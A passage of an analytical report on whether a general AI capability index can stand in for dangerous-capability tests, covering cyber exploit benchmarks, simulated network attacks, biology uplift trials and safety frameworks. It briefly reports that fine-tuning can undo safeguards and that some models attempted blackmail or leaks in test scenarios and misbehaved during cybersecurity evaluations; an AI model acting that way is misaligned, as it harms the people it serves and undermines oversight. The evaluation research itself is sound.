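The success rate is an imperfect measure of the model's ability because Amazon's safeguards also affected it. In one challenge, Amazon's content filters blocked the model before it could finish its answer. In several others, the model described a suitable approach but stopped before the final steps, which Krishna and colleagues attribute partly to safety training. The set of 40 challenges is also too small to detect modest gains, because at a success rate of 20% the standard error for each model is about six percentage points.

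Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses the company's 32-billion-parameter coding model, CWM, and compares four open-weight models. Two of the four also have a general score in Epoch AI's September 2026 table.

| Model | General ECI | WMDP, cyber questions | Cybench | Average steps completed on Hack The Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | 70.5% | 17.5% | 54.2% |
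| Qwen3-Coder | – | 69.0% | 25.0% | 53.7% |
| CWM | – | 63.6% | 25.0% | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 140.7 | 61.4% | 27.5% | 41.9% |

Cybench has 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. Meta counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Hack The Box provides practice machines for people learning to break into computer systems. None of the models fully compromised any of the ten machines, so the last column shows the share of intermediate steps completed.

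The model that scored highest on the cyber questions scored lowest on Cybench, and the model that scored lowest on the questions scored highest on Cybench. The general ECI would have predicted the order of Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b correctly on Cybench but wrongly on WMDP. The evidence for the Cybench order is weak, because the scores of 27.5% and 17.5% represent only 11 and 7 solved challenges. The nine-point difference on WMDP is larger than its margin of error.

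The models rank differently again on Hack The Box, where the two with the most cyber knowledge completed the most steps. This may be because Meta gave the models detailed information about the vulnerabilities and supplied the result of any step they failed. Knowledge may be more useful when someone else has already planned the attack. On Cybench, gpt-oss-120b's lead might have been larger without refusals, in which it sometimes described a strategy for solving a challenge but didn't try it.

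### The Cybench forecast was too low

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast Cybench scores from Chatbot Arena ratings, as they did for SWE-bench Verified. They predicted a score of 55% for January 2026 with their simple scaffold and 66% with the best available one. They thought the forecasts were so close because evaluators had put little effort into eliciting good Cybench results.

The forecast date for agents to reach 90% was around December 2026 with the best scaffolds (95% interval April 2026 to April 2029) and June 2027 with the simple scaffold.

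Agents reached that level much sooner. According to AI World, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 17%, successive versions of Claude Opus 4 scored in the 60s, 70s and 90s, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 100%. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, ten months before the central forecast for 90% and about two months before the start of the interval. AI World describes the Opus 4.6 result as success within 30 attempts, though 30 may be the number of runs that Anthropic averaged. The next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved all the challenges on the first attempt. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview "essentially saturates" Cybench.

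The January forecast for the best scaffold was probably also far too low. Claude Opus 4.5, the last Opus release before 4.6, came out in November 2025, so at least one of the scores in the 70s or 90s was probably available by the start of January. The forecast for the simple scaffold is harder to judge, because developers don't publish scores for agents limited to 50 messages.

The forecast rose by about 1.5 logits between January and December 2026, a rate of 1.7 a year. Claude's score rose from 17% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to at least 95% with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a gain of at least 4.5 logits in one year. The general ECI of the two models rose from 141.8 to 155.0, or about 13 points, which is close to the usual pace.

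General progress therefore wasn't unusually fast that year, but each gain in general ability raised Cybench scores by much more than the forecast implied. One possible reason is that the sigmoid was too shallow, because Pimpale and colleagues fitted it almost entirely to models without reasoning training. Better scaffolds and larger token budgets may also have contributed. Chatbot Arena ratings might have risen faster than expected too, but even a perfect forecast of general ability would probably not have made the Cybench forecast accurate.

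This failure is more serious than an error of a few points in a backtest, because a developer who relied on the 95% interval would have expected at least two more months to prepare safeguards when the score had already passed 90% on Cybench. However, the researchers chose 90% as an arbitrary marker of strong performance, and no developer's danger threshold depended on it.

### A general scale for cyber skills

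Now that models have saturated Cybench, forecasters can combine it with harder tests, as Epoch AI does in its Cyber ECI. The general ECI includes almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate calculation that adds 34.

Epoch AI first fits the usual equation to the general and cyber benchmarks together, which gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It then holds those values fixed and re-estimates each model's capability using only its cyber scores. Suppose a cyber test has a difficulty of 155, and the logit of a model's score rises by 0.15 for each ECI point. A model with a general ECI of 155 should score 50%. If it scores 68%, which is a logit of 0.75, its cyber capability on this test is five points higher, or 160. With several tests, the estimate is the capability that best fits all the scores.

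Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by repeating the calculation 2,000 times. It draws ten random samples from a model's cyber results for each of 200 versions of the benchmark difficulties and slopes. The published interval covers the middle 90% of the estimates.

The joint fit treats cyber tests as measures of the same single capability as all the other tests, which may hide some specialization. If evaluators run a new cyber test mainly on models that are unusually good at cyber for their general level, those models will score well and the fit will underestimate the test's difficulty. Their Cyber ECI will then understate how far their cyber ability exceeds their general level.

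Epoch AI finally rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the general scale. This lets readers compare a model's cyber and general scores, but it removes long-run differences in pace. If cyber ability rose by two raw units between those two models and general ability rose by one, both would show a gain of 20 points. If both continued at those rates, the two lines would keep rising equally fast.

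Sudden jumps remain visible after rescaling. In this example, a model 0.7 raw units above the cyber trend would be seven points above it on the new scale. Epoch AI therefore recommends using domain-specific scales to find one-off jumps or changes in a developer's relative strengths, but not to compare how quickly domains have progressed over several years.

### Mythos Preview's jump on the Cyber ECI

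Epoch AI applied a version of this method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks in June 2026. The benchmarks include capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Most of the others measure exploit development, or turning a known software weakness into a working attack. Only one focuses explicitly on defence.

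Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend in cyber scores since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four tests: AISI's simulated networks, the new exploit benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and a set of vulnerable programs for handling cryptocurrency.

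These figures are for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave selected partners in April 2026. An earlier version was close to GPT-5.5, which explains some of the public disagreement about whether the model was exceptional. Many of the first comparisons also used nearly saturated benchmarks, which could not show a difference between the two models.

On some of the new tests, the highest achievable score is well below 100%. ExploitGym contains 898 real vulnerabilities, but its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore sets the maximum at 65%. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 vulnerabilities, according to Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter of leading benchmark results, which is 17% of the total and 27% of the number Epoch AI expects to be exploitable. Epoch AI says its results barely change with the assumed maximum, as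 long as it is at least 50%.

The small number of tested models is harder to correct for. Doroshenko counts seven models with ExploitGym results and only four with results on OpenAI's simulated networks. With so few models, one unusual result can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope, and therefore every model's position on the scale.

### AISI's cyber trend

AISI measures cyber progress with a time horizon like METR's. This offers a partial check on the Cyber ECI, although the ECI includes some of AISI's other results. The main measure in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

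In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate for the period since late 2024 to 4.7 months. The length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was too early to tell whether they marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

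The size of the jump is uncertain because the tests were almost too easy. AISI had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task because, without this limit, their success rates were too high to calculate a task length. Human experts had completed just over a third of the tasks, so the difficulty of the rest is estimated.

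AISI also tested the same models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. The April version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. *How good is Mythos?* questions whether being the first to finish implies a large jump, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already come very close. Counting only complete attacks exaggerates a small improvement in the last few steps. But those steps may determine whether an attack does serious damage, so safety evaluators have reason to report both complete attacks and steps completed.

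### Ahead of the general factor, or only of the calendar

A model can be ahead of the cyber trend for its release date only because its general ability is also ahead of trend. A forecast based on the date would then be too low, but the general factor would still predict the model's cyber scores correctly. Checking for this requires comparing each model's general ability with its cyber scores.

GPT-5.5 has both a general and a cyber score. Epoch AI gives it a general ECI of 158.7 (90% interval 156.4 to 161.5). The trend line for general frontier progress was at about 160.2 when the model was released on 23 April 2026. GPT-5.5 was therefore roughly one month behind the general trend, but it was two to three months ahead of the cyber trend.

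GPT-5.5 fell below the frontier line in general ability partly because the line includes "Pro" versions, which scored higher than the standard versions released with them. GPT-5.5 was 1.5 points below the line at release, while the standard versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 1.7 to 1.8 points below it. Its general ability was therefore about normal for a standard version and doesn't explain its lead in cyber. But that lead is small, and its interval extends down to one month.

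Mythos Preview is harder to place because Epoch AI's September table has no general score for it. The general trend was at about 159.5 when Anthropic gave partners access to the model on 7 April, and it rises by about 14 points a year. By a rough calculation, Mythos Preview would have needed a general ECI of about 168 to be seven months ahead of that trend. The highest score in the table, for a model released two months later, is 162.5.

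General ability alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole seven-month lead. But a three-month lead, the low end of the interval, would correspond to a general ECI of about 163, which is close to the June record and seems possible for an unusually strong model. The calculation also assumes that a month of progress means the same thing on both trends, which start at different dates and use different models.

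Anthropic has a general score for Mythos Preview on its internal version of the index, but according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, too few results connect that version to the public one to compare scores directly.

Results on longer software tasks also suggest that the jump was larger in cyber than elsewhere. AISI calculated that the length of tasks models could complete in METR's tests doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4.0 months with it, so adding the model hardly changed the trend. Both figures use an 80% success rate, as AISI's cyber trend does. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* similarly describes Mythos Preview as modestly above METR's trend at 80%. At 50% it was on trend, but beyond the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable.

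Comparing models on a single cyber benchmark gives a less clear answer. CyScenarioBench, developed by the security company Irregular, tests whether agents can complete an entire attack.

| Model | General ECI | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 152.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 16.6% |
| Mythos Preview | – | 29.2% |
| Mythos 5 | – | 36.7% |

The three models with general scores are in the order that the general factor would predict. Mythos Preview did considerably better than Opus 4.8, which came out seven weeks later, so release dates would have predicted the wrong order for these two. But this doesn't show that Mythos Preview did better than its general ability implied. The gap between them is 0.7 logits, or about five ECI points if the test has a slope of 0.15 per point and less than two points if the slope is 0.4. The two scores of 0%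 do little to narrow down the slope, because they don't show how far below the test's range those models were.

Specialization can also look unimportant in more recent results, where large differences in general ability or price make little difference to the score. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) tests whether models can find and patch security bugs. In November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.3% and Kimi K3 scored 75.2%, although their general ECIs are 161.1 and 157.3. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at five cents per test, compared with about three dollars for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheap models may have caught up on this skill, or faulty problems may keep even the best models close to 80%.

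These comparisons suggest that the general factor gets much of the models' ranking right but can miss a jump equal to several months of cyber progress. The evidence is strongest for exploit development, where the new benchmarks could still distinguish between the best models, and weaker for discovering unknown vulnerabilities. According to Epoch AI, no unsaturated public benchmark measures how well models find vulnerabilities in source code.

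### From test scores to discovered vulnerabilities

Software companies provide some evidence about vulnerability discovery. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports roughly 1,500 new disclosures of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from notable organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the model's release.

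Organisations revise these records after publication. Epoch AI (2026) later raised the old monthly record from about 440 to about 490, so June's original figure is closer to three times the old record. The increase is still large, but it depends on the effort put into looking for bugs as well as the models' ability. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and the publicity probably led more people to look for bugs. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses if companies had spent as much on using them.

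The security startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI tools before trying Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

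curl is an unusually hard case, because earlier searches had already removed the easier bugs. Other companies were more impressed. Mozilla, for example, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of vulnerability. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery and that Mythos Preview's advantage may lie more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which bugs matter. Neither a general ECI nor a Cyber ECI would have been enough to forecast the spike in disclosures, since neither includes how much companies would spend.

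### From biology scores to laboratory work

In biology, outcomes depend on people as well as models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to succeed in what appears to be the virus-protocol study cited by CSIS. However, CSIS reports 4.7 times the odds, which can mean a smaller increase in the success rate. If 10% of people succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 34% succeeded with AI, or 3.4 times as many.

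The article draws on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers research on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help from AI. Measuring how much the AI contributed requires a comparison with similar people who don't have it.

The 2026 laboratory trial that CSIS describes randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet. Models that answered written questions well therefore didn't detectably improve the novices' practical work.

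The trial does not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. If the groups were about equally large, these percentages correspond to roughly four and five people. A simple 95% interval for the effect of AI then runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points. Even if AI had nearly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 12%, a trial of this size could easily have missed it.

The result also applies to only one generation of models. The highest general ECI was 147.5 in June 2025, for OpenAI's o3-pro, and 162.5 a year later. Forecasters cannot extrapolate from the trial to the newer models because it tested only one level of capability. To estimate how laboratory success rises with the general factor, researchers would have to repeat the trial with stronger models, using the same tasks and similarly inexperienced people.

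## Whether a general factor can stand in for specialised dangerous capabilities

According to the substitution claim, a developer who knows a model's score on the general factor would learn too little from testing the model in a hazardous domain to change a safety decision. The claim can hold even if the domain test is informative, as long as the developer would have chosen the same safeguards without it.

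How plausible this is depends on how close the model is to a threshold. Suppose a model's ability in some domain, measured in ECI points, equals its general level plus a residual with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the dangerous capability threshold is 165.

| General level | Chance that the domain ability is 165 or higher |
|---|---|
| 150 | 0.1% |
| 155 | 2% |
| 160 | 16% |
| 165 | 50% |
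| 170 | 84% |

For the model at 150, a domain test would almost certainly confirm what the developer expected. At 160, about one model in six would already be past the threshold, so few developers would want to guess without testing. The claim can therefore hold for weak models but stop holding as models get stronger, at a point determined by the size of the residuals.

### The case for relying on the index

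General and hazardous scores rise together, as the WMDP results show. Data for the index are also available early and take little extra work to collect, because developers already run ordinary benchmarks on every new model. Tests of hazardous abilities can require expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, or uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes such studies as resource-intensive.

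A single domain test can also be fragile, whereas a fault in one test matters less in an index that combines dozens. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an evaluation in which a model receives 50 groups of crashes from version 147 of the Firefox browser and has to turn one into a working exploit. Each model gets 250 attempts, but nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs, so the attempts provide much less independent evidence than 250 separate tests would. Anthropic also had to correct some of its Cybench results because the grader had marked successful submissions as wrong.

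This advantage shrinks at the frontier. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, Claude Opus 5 scores 162.1, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3, even though the estimate uses 40 benchmarks. If a domain test had 40 independent problems and each index point added 0.15 to the logit of the score, a model that solved half the problems would have an interval of about 4 points in either direction, no wider than the ECI interval.

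Refusals are another reason to trust the index. They make a model look less capable than it is on hazardous tasks, but it has no reason to refuse a mathematics problem. Anthropic runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to avoid this problem, but evaluators with access only to the public model can't.

Forecasters can't run a domain test on a future model, so they have to extrapolate from either the general index or earlier scores in that domain, which may be few or close to zero.

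These are good reasons to start with the index. Relying on it alone is justified only if the correlation holds among frontier models, the residuals are small when measured in time, and the link persists after training aimed at a particular domain.

### Correlation among frontier models

A correlation across all models says little about models of similar ability. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. If r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the spread of general ability in a narrower group as a share of the original spread, the correlation in the narrower group is

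ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with residuals of the same size at every level. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, it gives

0.27 / √(0.19 + 0.073) = 0.53.

The residuals are no larger in the narrower group than in the full group, but they account for most of the variation in domain scores because the models differ so little in general ability. If the scores follow a bell curve, the general factor would correctly order two randomly chosen models by domain score about 86% of the time in the full group and about 68% of the time in the narrower group, compared with 50% by chance.

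A spread of 30% is realistic. The ECI rose by 36 points from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, and the frontier rises by 30% of that amount in about nine months. Among the leading models of the past nine months, the correlation is therefore closer to 0.53 than to 0.9, even if it is excellent across generations.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the restricted form of Claude Fable 5, scores 161.3 on the company's index, which is statistically indistinguishable from Claude Opus 5's score. The two models are also nearly equal at finding vulnerabilities, but not at turning them into working exploits.

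| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147, attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, number of complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench, number of complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

OSS-Fuzz is Anthropic's internal test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in open-source software. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

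Part of the Firefox gap could arise because the exploit rate rises steeply with general ability. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the logit of the full-exploit rate rose by 2.4, while the public ECI rose by 3.9 points. If that slope is right, Mythos 5's lead over Opus 5 corresponds to only about 3 index points. A difference of this size could fall within the error bars on Anthropic's index, so the table may show either a specialised skill or an undetected difference in general ability. In either case, a safety team that had only the index would have expected the two models to get equal results.

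AISI's results, which Anthropic reproduces in the same card, support the index. AISI gave an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 three simulated networks to attack and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The snapshot completed an attack on an enterprise network in eight of ten attempts. On a better-defended network, which no model has fully compromised, it got as far as step 22 of 23, one step further than the other two models, although it completed fewer steps on average. So even within cybersecurity, the index predicted performance well on one kind of task but poorly on another.

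The index would probably also have led to the right safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5 protections against cyber misuse similar to those of Fable 5, and a developer who knew only that the two models had equal general scores might have done the same. By the strict wording of the substitution claim, the exploit results didn't change Anthropic's decision much. They could matter more to a developer who treats finding flaws differently from exploiting them, as Anthropic partly does. Opus 5's safeguards let any user have it search source code for vulnerabilities but block searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to want.

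### How many months a residual is worth

Residuals matter to a developer because they change the date on which a model crosses a threshold. If the frontier gains 15 index points a year, a model that is 9 points ahead in one domain reaches a threshold in that domain

9 / 15 × 12 = 7.2 months

before the general index would suggest. The same lead costs more time when general progress is slower. At 7 points a year, roughly the pace that earlier estimates imply if training compute stopped growing, it would be worth 15 months.

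A correlation of 0.9 doesn't rule out leads of this size. If models are spread evenly over the 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, a correlation of 0.9 implies residuals with a standard deviation of about 5 points, or four months of progress. That is a reasonable error for a forecast, but about one model in 28 would still be at least 9 points ahead. Among twelve independent releases, the chance of at least one such lead would be about one in three. The chance would be lower for twelve real releases, because successive versions of a model resemble each other. The first model to cross a threshold is likely to have an unusually large lead in that domain, so the typical residual is a poor basis for planning.

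Mythos Preview's estimated cyber lead of seven months is about this large. Whether a general index would have given any warning of it depends on the index. The model appeared to be above the earlier trend on Anthropic's version, though with large error bars. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside parties estimated it to be on trend on Epoch AI's version. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty.

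Mythos Preview is evidence against using a general factor in place of tests for specialised dangerous capabilities. Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its cyber capabilities, which included discovering unknown vulnerabilities and often exploiting them with little human steering. A general score that was on trend would have given no reason to restrict access.

A developer could compensate by acting early. With residuals of 5 points and a threshold at 165, it would have to introduce safeguards at a general level of about 157 to have less than a 5% chance that a model is already past the threshold. That is six or seven months before a typical model needs them. This may be acceptable for some hazards, but safeguards also block legitimate work, and a domain test would often show that they could be introduced later.

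### Training aimed at one domain

The calculations so far treat residuals as accidents. Developers can also produce them deliberately, by adding training in one domain or withholding it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, removing documents related to hazardous biology for all but the baseline model. To find these documents, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, then flagged any training document containing at least two of the terms. The stricter filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. In the last stage of training, the weaker filter used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and restore those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for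 training.

The filtered models had much less of the targeted knowledge, as measured by the biology questions in WMDP, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. A curve that predicts WMDP scores from a general factor would have predicted the same score for the filtered and unfiltered models. A curve based on training compute would have done the same, because all the models were the same size and were trained on the same amount of text.

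O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, but the models proved substantially resistant. Safeguards added after training are much weaker. According to the paper, a few hundred steps of additional training can consistently undo existing ones. An open-weight model's effective ability in a hazardous domain can therefore change after release, while its published general score stays the same.

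This result has limits. The models were small, and the unfiltered one scored only 50% on WMDP's four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering removed what the models knew, but apparently not their ability to work with new information, so general ability may become a better predictor again once a model has access to good documents.

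Filtering also produces the less worrying kind of error, because it makes the index overestimate the danger. Commercial developers have tried something similar. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying it experimented with "efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. That model was on trend on Anthropic's general index. It was weaker in cybersecurity than Mythos Preview, but it was also weaker overall, so the comparison doesn't show how well the reduction worked.

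The opposite error occurs with models built for one purpose. Epoch AI warns that these may have a low ECI, and some have none. ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences, can help predict whether a modified virus shell will assemble correctly. It can't answer the questions in a language benchmark, so it has no ECI, and an evaluator who screened models by their general score would miss it.

A language model with extra training in cyber offence would be a less extreme case. If that training left out all other skills, the general score might even fall as the model became more dangerous. The general index would still have some value if developers always improved such skills along with other skills. That depends on why benchmark scores rise together.

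### One underlying ability, or everything at once

In the Epoch AI article that described "Claudiness", Greg Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant factor. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that only look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

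AI capabilities have looked specialised at some times and general at others. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks at once.

Benchmark scores would look roughly the same with or without a single underlying ability, but the two cases differ in whether the link between general and hazardous ability is likely to last. If there is a single underlying ability, the link should survive changes in developers' priorities. A lab that concentrated on office software would still make its model better at cyber attacks, even if it didn't want to. General progress would then be a fairly reliable warning of hazardous skills, and it would be difficult to remove one of those skills without harming the model's other abilities.

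If benchmark scores reflect many separate abilities, a general score tracks a dangerous skill only as long as developers keep investing in all of them. Burnham points out that developers would then have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark. A dangerous skill would rise with the general score if it was close to something customers want, as exploit development is to programming. Skills with little commercial use could fall behind. A government or criminal group that paid for one skill alone could move far ahead in it, and a general score would not show this.

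Burnham considers "Claudiness" a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because the strengths of Anthropic's models didn't extend to advanced mathematics. He suggests that heavy spending by developers on specialised training environments would be stronger evidence, though even that is compatible with training that generalises well.

One proposed test is to find an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on and see whether its scores follow the general factor. One difficulty is that outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Another is that benchmarks attract attention when leading models do badly on them, which makes exceptions look more common than they are. Scores on the image version of Raven's matrices hardly followed those on standard benchmarks, which may be an example of both problems.

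An experiment would be more convincing than another correlation. Researchers could train one of two copies of a model further in a single domain, then test both copies in all the others. If most of the gain spread to those domains, that would favour one underlying ability, but if it stayed in the trained domain, the index would deserve less trust. *Deep Ignorance* reports nearly the reverse experiment, in which models were weakened in one domain and the loss stayed there. But it concerned knowledge, which is probably easier to separate than skills such as planning or finding errors.

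Opus 5 provides some evidence that general improvement spreads to specialised skills. Anthropic says that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, yet the model's rate of full Firefox exploits was six times that of Opus 4.8. The gain probably came from general improvement in programming and agentic work. Mythos 5's further lead is evidence against such spread, unless it only reflects imprecision in the index. Improvement seems most likely to spread readily between similar skills and less readily to distant ones. If so, the index should predict cyber skills better than hands-on biology skills, but training that targets cyber directly could also more easily make its cyber predictions wrong.

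### Ability and behaviour

A general factor measures what a model can do. Safety decisions also depend on what the model tends to do, such as whether it carries out a harmful request or obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a document.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents and compared the results with the models' general knowledge. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an agent did and judges whether each was unsafe. The relationship with general knowledge depended on how the researchers scored the answers.

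| Way of scoring R-Judge | Rank correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|
| F1 (the benchmark's headline metric) | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy (average success on unsafe and harmless records) | 0.71 |
| Specificity (share of harmless records judged harmless) | 0.16 |

All three rows use the same models and the same answers. More knowledgeable models were better at spotting unsafe records, which raises F1 and balanced accuracy, but hardly better at not flagging harmless ones. An evaluator could therefore report that safety judgement follows general knowledge, or that it doesn't, depending on the metric. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the headline metric, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

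Small samples of models can give misleading correlations. Among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, but with 20 models the correlation was only 0.16. Evaluators of frontier models rarely have even nine models to compare.

Models with more general knowledge also tended to do better on customer-service tasks (correlation +0.60) and worse at avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). About 20 models are too few to establish a general rule, but a high general score is not evidence of good behaviour.

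Some safety scores mix ability with behaviour. AgentHarm, for example, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its score doesn't distinguish refusing from failing. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models, had the best safety score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, possibly because it couldn't do the tasks. If so, a more capable successor with the same willingness to help would get a much worse safety score.

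Models' safety behaviour seems to have some consistency that general capability doesn't explain. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some correlation is unsurprising because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. The median correlation across all the safety benchmarks was only 0.22. These results show no sign of a general safety factor comparable to the general capability factor.

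A model's behaviour can change a safety judgement. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because of uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

### How developers use general indices

Anthropic uses its index mainly for a threshold on the pace of AI research. Its safety policy requires stronger measures if AI can replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speeds up progress. To check the second condition, Anthropic fits two lines to its frontier models' scores over time, much as Ho and colleagues did, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

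With Mythos Preview, this ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold, a doubling of progress attributable to AI, even though most of this range is above two. After interviewing the people involved, it credited the gains to advances by human researchers. It also noted that the slope reflects work done with earlier models, so it can't show what Mythos Preview itself will contribute. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, because research also needs computing power.

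Outsiders can't check the most important of these reasons, because Anthropic keeps the details of the research advances confidential. The episode still shows that, even without measurement error, the index's trend can show that progress has sped up but not why.

Anthropic assesses separately whether a model can help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and whether it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It also has dedicated tests for cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports separate evaluations for weapons, AI research and misalignment, even though the model did not advance the company's frontier.

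Anthropic may skip uplift trials and similarly expensive studies for models that don't push the capability frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. This rule comes closest to letting general capability stand in for specialised tests, though only for models no stronger than one the company has already assessed. Anthropic applied the rule to Opus 5's biological abilities and used only automated tests.

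But Anthropic didn't rely on the general index to decide that Opus 5 was no stronger in biology. On the automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. For example, it scored 0.59 on virology questions with images, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Anthropic then cited a less formal experiment, in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 designs in its first attempt, without achieving the required precision, and none in its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

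Three runs are very little evidence, and the earlier snapshot may have been weaker than the released model. If the difference is real, a long, open-ended task revealed a weakness that did not show up in the general index or the short biology tests, and that weakness matters for the expert work the threshold describes.

Other companies' safety frameworks also treat hazards separately. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve of them and found that they tend to focus on predefined categories, such as cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A general index could not easily replace domain assessments in frameworks structured this way. But the commitments are often vague, using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", so a framework organised by domain doesn't guarantee any particular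 amount of testing.

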